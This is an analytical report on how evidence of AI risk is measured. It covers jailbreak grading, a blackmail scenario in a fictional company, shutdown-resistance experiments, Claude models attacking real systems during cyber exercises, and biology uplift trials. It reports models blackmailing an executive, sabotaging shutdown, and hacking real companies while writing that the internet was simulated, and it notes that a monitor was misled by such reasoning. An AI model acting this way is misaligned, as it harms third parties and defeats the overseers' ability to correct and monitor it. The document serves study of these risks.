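| PAIR | About 91% on school maths, over 80% on the hardest competition problems |
| TAP and MultiJail | Over 40% on the hardest competition problems |
| Many-shot and fine-tuning | Little on school maths or biology |

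The original model got 94% of the school maths questions right, so after PAIR it would have got about 8% right. How often a jailbreak got past refusals was a poor predictor of how much ability the model kept, and larger models lost about as much as smaller ones. But Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused because of its own safety training, lost at most 26%, even though two of the jailbreaks got answers from it more than 99% of the time. Readers therefore can't reduce all published success rates by one standard amount. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also doubt that such maths questions represent real malicious requests.

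Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, reported that a widely used way of grading with GPT-4 overstates success by 27% on average. The figure is in percentage points, so the relative error is much larger. They tested five jailbreaks on four models, with 200 requests for each combination. Averaging their results gives:

| Grader | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Five graduate students, by majority vote | 11% |
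| The new grader that Liu and colleagues propose | 10% |
| StrongREJECT | 21% |
| HarmBench, a model trained to classify answers | 36% |
| GPT-4 | 39% |
| Any answer without a standard refusal phrase | 70% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 2% |

GPT-4 therefore counted about three and a half times as many successes as the students did. It also ranked the jailbreaks in the wrong order. Against GPT-3.5, it placed one of the five jailbreaks second, with a 50% success rate, while the students placed it last, with 6.5%. A developer who trusted the automated grades would have spent time on the wrong problem.

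HarmBench had almost no bias in the comparison by Souly and colleagues, but here it gave a success rate more than three times the students'. This may be partly because the students counted only detailed, correct answers as successes, while the earlier raters could give partial credit. Each study also promotes a new grader, which naturally does well in its inventors' own test. But each found that counting every answer without a refusal as a success greatly overstates how often a jailbreak produces useful help.

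Detailed instructions can still be wrong. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) built a grader that splits an answer into steps, searches the web for evidence on each step and checks the order of the steps. They ran it on 245 answers that four public benchmarks had counted as successes. It rejected 58 of them (24%), but the share varied from none of 77 in one benchmark to 26 of 51 in another. Nobody independently checked which was right when the new grader and the benchmarks disagreed.

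Wu and colleagues also collected 154 deliberately false answers that models gave instead of refusing. Five existing grading methods counted between 57% and 96% of these as successful jailbreaks. The new method still counted 42%, and in a follow-up check it also passed instructions too vague to follow.

False instructions are still a failure of the safeguards if the model should have refused, as with a request for help making a biological weapon. A report that says "the model failed to refuse 70% of requests" can be accurate even if none of the answers would work. It overstates the rate only if it says that the model gave harmful help 70% of the time. (A scale that grades jailbreaks by severity, discussed later, avoids reducing them all to success or failure.)

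None of this shows that researchers inflated their results on purpose. Huang and colleagues list seven jailbreak studies that define success differently, from a response that contains no refusal words to one that violates a company's safety policy. A researcher promoting a new jailbreak could choose the test that makes it look most successful, but might also search for refusal words because that test is the cheapest and easiest to run.

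### Blackmail in a fictional company

Jailbreak studies examine how a model responds to harmful requests, while other researchers build scenarios to see whether a model will do harm without being asked. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic misalignment*, models played an assistant called Alex that could read and send a fictional company's emails. In the main version, Alex had instructions to serve American interests. The emails revealed that the company was changing direction, that an executive named Kyle would replace Alex that afternoon with a model that had different goals, and that Kyle was having an affair.

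Anthropic ran this scenario 100 times on each of 16 models. It also ran a version in which Alex had no particular goal and the replacement model shared the company's priorities. The table gives blackmail rates for some of the models.

| Model | Conflicting goals and replacement | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
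| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. Access to an embarrassing secret therefore wasn't enough.

Critics object that the scenario was built to produce this result, and the study's description supports them. Anthropic wrote the emails to suggest that blackmail was the only way out. In them, colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and Kyle's likely successors agreed with the plan. Anthropic also kept revising the prompts to make two of its own models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, more likely to misbehave. It disclosed all of this and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. Fortune (2025) reported the company's warning that it had deliberately limited the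 models' choices.

Opus 4's 96% is probably an accurate rate for that prompt, and anyone who reran it on the same model should get a similar result. But the rate doesn't measure how likely Opus 4 is to blackmail its user. The tuning affects the rates for other companies' models less, because Anthropic didn't revise the prompts to elicit blackmail from them, but those models had the same lack of alternatives.

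To estimate the consequences, a reader would need two more numbers:

harmful acts = number of tasks × share of tasks with such a dilemma × chance of harm in the dilemma

The experiment measures only how often a model attempts blackmail once it faces a dilemma like Alex's. If a model carried out a billion tasks a year and one in a hundred million involved such a dilemma, a 96% rate would mean about ten blackmail attempts a year. If one in ten thousand did, it would mean 96,000. Nobody knows which guess is closer, and some attempts would fail.

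Defenders of such experiments reply that a stress test is supposed to show what can happen. This answers the claim that safety training reliably stops models from choosing blackmail, because a single contrived case can refute it. Anthropic drew roughly this conclusion. It made the same argument for a more extreme scenario, in which the model could cancel an emergency alert and leave the executive to die. Opus 4 did so in 65% of runs. Anthropic called the set-up "extremely contrived" and said it was meant to test whether there was anything models wouldn't do. But the stress-test defence only covers claims about what is possible, and a chart of percentages encourages readers to think about how often something happens.

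The models may also have recognized the scenario as fictional and played along. In 500 more runs, Anthropic told Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test. The model committed blackmail in 55.1% of the 107 runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the 324 runs in which it wrote that it was in a test. Anthropic suggests that its experiments may therefore understate how badly models would behave in more realistic settings.

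The comparison is suggestive, but the researchers didn't randomly assign the model's view of the situation. Something else about a run may have led the model both to call the situation real and to choose blackmail. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its actions.

### Resistance to shutdown

The same year, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut down their computer. According to *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sometimes sabotaged the shutdown, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always followed the instruction.

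Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested whether ambiguous instructions, rather than self-preservation, explained the models' behaviour. The models had conflicting instructions to finish the maths and to accept the shutdown, and were not told which mattered more. The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several versions of the task.

| Version of the task | Runs in which the model complied at once |
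|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the maths is finished | 100% |

With the clearer instructions, o3 and OpenAI's o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each version. (A model that never fails in 1,000 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.)

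The 7% covers only the shutdowns in which Gemini complied immediately. Google DeepMind counted anything else as a failure, including looking at files or trying to hand in answers early, while Palisade counted only successful sabotage. Quoting the other 93% as a rate of sabotage would therefore overstate how often Gemini sabotaged shutdown.

DeepMind's main argument is that a strong drive to survive should have been most visible when models learned that a newer model would replace them, and it wasn't. The researchers concluded that the scenario mainly showed a risk of accidents from unclear instructions, though they didn't rule out a mild preference for survival. DeepMind makes Gemini and benefits from the milder explanation, but its instructions also worked on OpenAI's models.

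Palisade answered with a much larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. It confirms that clearer and stronger instructions affect the result, but some models still resisted. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Palisade told models in one prompt that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Resistance mostly fell, but Grok 4's rose from 93% to 97%. Palisade considered unclear instructions and survival behaviour as causes, but said that these "can't be the whole explanation."

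Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer prompts and agreed that they worked less well than its own. It took this as more evidence that small changes in wording have large effects. That explanation is reasonable for models whose behavior stops completely under one wording, but it is less convincing for Grok 4, which DeepMind didn't test.

In the discussion below DeepMind's post, a commenter objected that a model doesn't need a survival instinct to resist shutdown. The commenter argued that a model that reasons well will notice that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, and that its compliance with an explicit order may only show that obedience currently outweighs that reasoning. One of the researchers replied that a model trying to finish an assigned task is much less worrying than one with lasting goals of its own, because developers could write the right limits into its instructions.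 The main question is whether general instructions would also work in situations nobody had foreseen.

*AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* argues that unclear instructions could explain the blackmail as well. The blackmail experiment gives some reason to doubt this. When Anthropic told Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, blackmail fell only from 96% to 37% of runs. The rule was clear, but it didn't say whether it outranked the model's primary goal. Adding a sentence that says it does, as DeepMind did for shutdown, would test the explanation directly.

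A later Google DeepMind study, described in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), found that scheming almost disappeared when prompts stopped stressing the importance of the model's goal. Such language almost never appeared in the prompts businesses use. But Dawn Song, whose team found models sabotaging the shutdown of other models, told Fortune that her team's prompts contained no such language, so emphasis on a goal can't explain every result of this kind.

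### The comparison with talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, makes a broader criticism of research on AI scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't share. It compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Herbert Terrace's team at first thought a chimpanzee called Nim was forming sentences in sign language. After studying video recordings, Terrace concluded that Nim was largely imitating and responding to his teachers.

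Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in work on scheming. They say researchers rely too much on striking anecdotes, often run experiments without proper control conditions, and haven't clearly defined what would count as scheming. They also object to saying that a model "wants" or "knows" something when the experiment hasn't shown that it does. They present this as a case for better methods, not for ignoring the risk.

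The blackmail and shutdown studies avoid some of these problems. Both repeated their scenarios many times, and Anthropic included a control without a threat or a conflict. But that control didn't test whether the models were confused about which instruction took priority. DeepMind's experiment did test this for shutdown, and is close to what Summerfield and colleagues asked for.

The criticism of mentalistic language applies more to interpretations than to consequences. A program that disables its own off switch causes the same immediate trouble whether or not it wants to survive. Mental terms can also be useful when they lead to testable predictions. For example, a model with a survival drive should resist more when it faces replacement, and DeepMind's results counted against such a drive. Careless talk about what a model believes can also make a result sound too mild, as happened when Claude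 attacked real computers in 2026.

### Attacks on the real internet

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. A fuller assessment in September added a fourth. In each exercise, the model was asked to find a secret on a fictional target and was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

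| Model | What it did | What it wrote about the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Called the internet a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into one outside system, then stopped | Called it a copy of the internet until it recognised a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the target; in one run, copied user data and deleted an account | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
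| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outside machine and read someone's personal information | Assumed it was part of the exercise |

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude had repeatedly written that the internet was simulated, so the company concluded that the model had attacked real targets by mistake. In September, Anthropic said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. It now blamed biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the faulty set-up.

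Experiments on the Mythos 5 run support the harsher view. Researchers showed each piece of evidence from the run separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the attack, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only 1% of its actions. They also replayed the moment before the model committed to publishing the malicious software, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without those signs. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from using that route.

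For Opus 4.7, by contrast, evidence that the company was a real, established business made almost no difference, and the model still engaged with the company's website in about two-thirds of replays. A notice that access wasn't permitted cut this to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read the site. A direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. A single label such as "misaligned" would hide this difference, which matters to anyone trying to fix the problem.

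The model's account of events could also mislead a severity rater. When Anthropic ran one of its automated monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because the model's written reasoning led it to judge that nothing real was at stake. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about half.

The damage was real but limited. Anthropic believes the 15 systems belonged to security companies that were checking new software for threats, and the package was online for less than an hour. Tests suggested that safeguards on its released models would have blocked the three main incidents. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. But the search doesn't give a useful rate of such incidents, because most of those transcripts probably didn't combine an open internet connection with an instruction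 to hack something.

Anthropic replaced a mild explanation with a more damaging one, which makes the new explanation more credible. The company's more comforting claims, such as that this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, deserve more caution until METR finishes its independent investigation.

These incidents considerably weaken a common argument for dismissing laboratory results as artificial, which is that the model knows it is in a test and would behave differently in reality. Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems. If a model can mistake reality for a test, or convince itself that it is in one, then its behaviour in tests is evidence of what it might do in reality.

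But the incidents don't vindicate every staged scenario. Claude had instructions to hack a target, and the exercises ran without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. That looks more like DeepMind's account of shutdown resistance, in which a model pursues its task too stubbornly, than a model fighting for its survival.

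Rates from artificial tests are also hard to interpret. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks these rates are probably too high, because the AI system running the test tries to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model had also written, this time correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. Opus 4 had shown the opposite pattern in the blackmail study, misbehaving more often when it called the situation real. So there is no simple rule for adjusting a laboratory rate up or down to predict what a model will do outside the laboratory.

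Anthropic's tests before the release of Mythos 5 had been too reassuring. They never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real, and they gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic had trained two versions of the model, one with extra training in accepting failure and respecting limits. The version without that training scored slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the extra training a mistake.

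## Dangerous capability claims compared with trials and forecasts

A developer who warns that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon is partly predicting what people could do with the model's help, and researchers can test that prediction with harmless materials. Two developers gave such warnings in 2025. That summer, 153 novices tried to do virology, half of them with help from leading AI models.

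### From a test score to an attack

The warnings began with scores on tests such as SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix failed laboratory experiments. Ho and Berg (2025) report in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* that expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of the experts on such questions by early 2025.

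A high score doesn't mean that a novice could use the same knowledge to hurt anyone. An attacker also has to turn the model's answers into a workable plan, obtain materials and a laboratory, do the practical work, and release the result. Much of the practical work depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. In simplified form:

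chance of success = plan × materials × laboratory work × release

Suppose an untrained attacker who reaches any of the four stages has a 20% chance of completing it. The chance of completing all four is then 0.16%. A model that doubles the chance of a good plan raises this to 0.32%, and one that doubles the chance at every stage raises it to about 2.6%. If the attacker cannot do the laboratory work, the overall chance is zero however good the plan is.

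Ho and Berg conclude that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little danger, but that a high score is ambiguous. Question-and-answer tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and these tests hardly touch hands-on skill or access to a laboratory. (Ho and Berg also suspect that sceptics exaggerate the importance of hands-on skill.)

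### Acting without proof

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of stronger protections against theft of the model and against its misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company's policy requires these protections when a model reaches a danger threshold, or when the company hasn't established that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the protections and might remove them if it concluded the model was below the threshold.

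One reason for the decision was a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of eight to ten people, some with only the internet and others with a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. According to *Primers • Claude 4*, a summary of the system card, the internet group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, each ±13 points. That is an uplift of 2.53, below the 2.8 limit Anthropic had set for acceptable risk.

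If the 13 points are 95% margins, the true uplift could have been from about 1.4 to 4.4. Anthropic was therefore right that this trial couldn't rule out an uplift above its limit. It also couldn't show that the model was above the limit, or that any of the plans would have worked.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* classed the agent, which can browse the web and run programs, as "High" in biological and chemical capability. OpenAI defined High as being able to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. It said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but argued that earlier models had nearly reached the threshold and that several small improvements could together move a model past it.

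The test results were mixed. The agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting and scored below the median expert at correcting laboratory protocols. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions from SecureBio, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. But SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually failed and that required searching the literature, so the comparison shows the value of searching rather than a general advance. Seven outside experts thought the agent could greatly help people who have laboratory experience, but they also found errors in its advice that could waste months of a semi-experienced attacker's work.

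Both decisions were reasonable under the earlier rule for when to raise an alarm, because safeguards that block some legitimate questions and use extra computing power do far less harm than an epidemic would. Ho and Berg took much the same view of Opus 4. They thought Anthropic was largely justified even though the existing evaluations were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make bioweapons.

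But "cannot rule out" partly reflects the quality of the tests. A developer with poor tests can say it about almost any capable model, and no later result will prove the developer wrong. OpenAI repeated its July wording almost unchanged for GPT-5 in August. Readers would learn more from the phrase if developers also said how likely they thought the model was to have crossed the threshold, and what result would persuade them that it hadn't.

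### How precaution became proof

Some news reports presented these precautions as findings. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) said Anthropic had classified Opus 4 as Level 3, "meaning it poses 'significantly higher risk.'" But the level described the protections, and Anthropic hadn't decided whether the model needed them. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* was more careful, saying the newest models "might be capable" of helping terrorists.

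Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) reported that OpenAI had classed the agent as High because it could potentially "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". The quotation is accurate, but in OpenAI's sentence it follows "we do not have definitive evidence that this model could". Semafor left out that clause and presented a capability OpenAI had not definitively shown as the reason for the classification.

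Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid...*, did include the missing caveat. The Fortune article quotes a post by Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who wrote that the company couldn't say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm. But the headline and the article's own explanation of the "High" rating present the ability as established. Barak also mixed the two messages, writing in the same post that "the risk is very real".

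By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones.

| Model | Developer's decision | What the developer said about the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Level 3 protections | Not yet determined whether the model needed them |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Treated as High | No definitive evidence that it met the definition |
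| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Treated as High | The same |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | Treated as CB-1, with Level 3 protections | Not CB-2 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | Treated as CB-1 | Not CB-2 |

Anthropic still writes that it "treats" Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which doesn't commit the company to saying that anyone has demonstrated them. By contrast, it concluded that the models were below the CB-2 threshold, so a mistake there would leave the public with too little protection.

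### Novices in a laboratory

The most direct evidence on the 2025 warnings comes from Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Earlier trials of practical laboratory work had ten or fewer participants or were very short. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) mentions one with eight people that found no uplift, although everyone did surprisingly well at the fairly basic tasks.

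The Active Site participants had 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025. The three core tasks were to keep human cells growing, assemble two pieces of circular DNA, and produce a type of virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Together, these tasks resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

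The trial randomly assigned 76 people to a group with ordinary internet access and 77 to a group that could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 at the start, and GPT-5 for the last two weeks. The developers' safety filters were off. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
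|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.60) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (1.02–1.60) |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

(The intervals for growing cells are approximate and come from the published counts. The five tasks in the last row include two simpler ones, measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA.)

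Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without, so the trial was much less informative than you would expect from its size. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. At the top of the interval, 2.62, AI would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%. The trial therefore makes a very large average effect unlikely but doesn't show that AI was useless.

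There were some signs that AI helped. People with AI grew cells about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. But the researchers devised the pooled estimate of 1.42 after seeing how few people had finished, and the result for regular attenders is one of several comparisons, so both are weaker evidence than the main result would have been if more people had succeeded.

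The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic co-sponsored the work. AI developers might welcome a finding that their products don't help amateur virologists, but the funders and researchers had little room to steer the result. The funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered the main outcome before the trial started and wrote their analysis plan before learning who had used AI.

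The trial's results are consistent with the developers' decisions but not with the headlines. Anthropic and OpenAI had said they couldn't rule out serious help for novices, and the trial's interval still didn't rule out modest help. Readers told that such models already enabled novices to make a weapon would have expected far more than four successes in 77, especially since the researchers supplied the laboratory and all the materials.

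### Why the models didn't help more

One explanation is that the novices lacked practical skill, which is hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks with colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They focused on how participants chose which pieces of DNA to join, a task that can be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but only 12 of them made the correct DNA, so most of the failures seemed to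 come from a lack of practical skill.

However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 33 were using the right pieces, and only 29 of those were also using a suitable method. The success rate at the practical stage could have been as high as 12 in 29 (41%) rather than 12 in 56 (21%). The 41% figure probably overstates how easy the practical work was, because people who made the right choices may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, at least 27 people failed before their practical skill could have made a difference.

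If bad advice was a large part of the problem, better models could remove it. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift, a reasonable prediction that trials have not yet confirmed.

Jia, Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial supports them on growing cells, which more than half of the internet-only group managed, but about 93% of that group failed to complete all three core tasks. SecureBio's work depends on concern about biological risk, so its predictions warrant more caution than its recount of the notebooks, which other researchers could repeat.

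### Larger effects on a computer

Novices gained far more from AI when the work was entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people without specialist biology experience on problems from eight sets of test questions and design tasks. Some had up to 13 hours for a problem. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had taken four of the tests without AI, and novices with AI did better than them on three.

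Both studies used models from about mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the models can't explain the contrast with the laboratory trial. The tasks are a better explanation. On a multiple-choice question, a novice can copy the model's answer without understanding it, and a correct answer completes the task. The models alone often outscored the novices using them on these tests, so the novices' involvement sometimes lowered the score. In the laboratory, a novice must carry out the advice correctly, notice when it is wrong, and succeed at many steps in a row.

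The two ratios also measure different things. The 4.16 compares accuracy on questions, while the laboratory trial's 0.79 compares the shares of people who finished a whole sequence. A report that quoted only one ratio could make the same generation of models look alarming or harmless.

The computer study has weaknesses of its own. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI, so they knew what the researchers were comparing, and a few people found some of the questions online. Staff at SecureBio, which had developed several of the tests, also co-wrote the study. These problems might change the size of the effect, but they are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

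### Forecasts that were too high and too low

The Forecasting Research Institute asked people to predict the laboratory trial before the results came out. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, report the median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete the core tasks. (Superforecasters are people with a strong record of accurate predictions.)

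| Group | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, so the true success rate with AI was probably no higher than about 13%, and the overall forecast of 27% was clearly too high. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mainly because they greatly overestimated what novices could do even without AI. The forecasters could have made these errors without a motive to exaggerate. The virologists, for example, may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

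The Institute's earlier study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), found the opposite error. Experts expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test later than it did. The study asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the danger from future models. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching the virologists on that test.

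So biosecurity experts underestimated how quickly AI would improve at virology questions and overestimated how much it would help a novice in the lab. Whether they seem alarmist about AI depends on which forecast you check.

The forecasters changed their estimates only slightly after the trial. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also said they would put the risk at about 0.7% if a later trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would therefore roughly double their pre-trial estimate, presumably because an attacker still needs motive, materials and a way to release the virus.

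### An outside review of a reassuring decision

In a September 2026 review of the public evidence, outside reviewers agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 but thought the evidence was thin. It relied heavily on the subjective judgement of what may have been fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons.

The reviewers also suspected that one automated test, which compared Mythos 5.1 with people on an RNA design task, had understated the model's ability. They estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. Models often do better on hard problems with more computing power, so a larger computing budget might have raised the score. The reviewers asked Anthropic to show how the score changed as the budget grew.

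The reviewers' strongest complaint was that Anthropic hadn't disclosed any outside check of its chemical and biological findings, although it had let outsiders examine a near-final version of the model for other risks, such as acting autonomously. The review identifies two ways a reassuring decision could be wrong without any dishonesty, through a weak test or through the errors of a small group of judges whom nobody outside the company had checked. It doesn't show that Mythos 5.1 is above the threshold.

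### What a trial can settle

A randomised trial can estimate the average uplift for the kind of people who took part, using the models they had, on the tasks they attempted. The Active Site trial did this well enough to change some experts' minds. It also measured what novices can do without AI, which people had disagreed about.

A group's average result is weak evidence about rare successes. Suppose that AI enabled one novice in 200 to complete a dangerous project that they couldn't have completed without it. A group of 77 would include no such person about 68% of the time, and including one would barely change the average. At the same rate, AI would enable about five of every 1,000 people who wanted to do harm to complete the project.

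Trials with novices also leave out skilled attackers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists had used Claude for worrying research. Trials of expert teams would be much harder to run, since experts are scarce and success at novel research is difficult to define.

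A trial's conditions can bias its result in either direction. Active Site gave people a working laboratory, which a real attacker might struggle to get. But its participants had only eight weeks and couldn't study outside their sessions. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. A determined attacker could spend much longer learning to use the tools.

New models also come out faster than trials can be completed. According to METR's account, by a researcher who worked on the Active Site trial, the trial cost $1.9 million and needed four people's full attention for over a year. Four new leading models appeared during the trial, and developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests developers use for each release still predict what people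 can do. If a trial later found a problem, developers could tighten the safeguards on a model they host, but not on one whose files people had already downloaded.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes some of the newer tests that OpenAI used in November 2026. One asked a model to predict which hypotheses unpublished experiments would support, and another had it modify the DNA of harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. These tests cover more of the work than multiple-choice questions do, but the 2025 results give good reason to check scores from simulated experiments against how people perform in a real laboratory.

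## The 2026 Fable 5 jailbreak dispute and the scale that followed

In June 2026, US officials took little more than a day to decide that a jailbreak justified restricting two of the world's most capable AI models, whereas uplift trials take months. Anthropic, which makes both models, said the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. The two sides had no common scale to settle the question, and Anthropic and several partners began drafting one afterwards.

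### From a test at Amazon to an export order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it.

Within days, researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day.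 He added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models, not just Anthropic's.

Amazon may have tested the model on its own initiative or at the White House's request, according to Fortune (2026), which also notes that an unnamed source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If the source is right, Amazon's warning was a response to that request.

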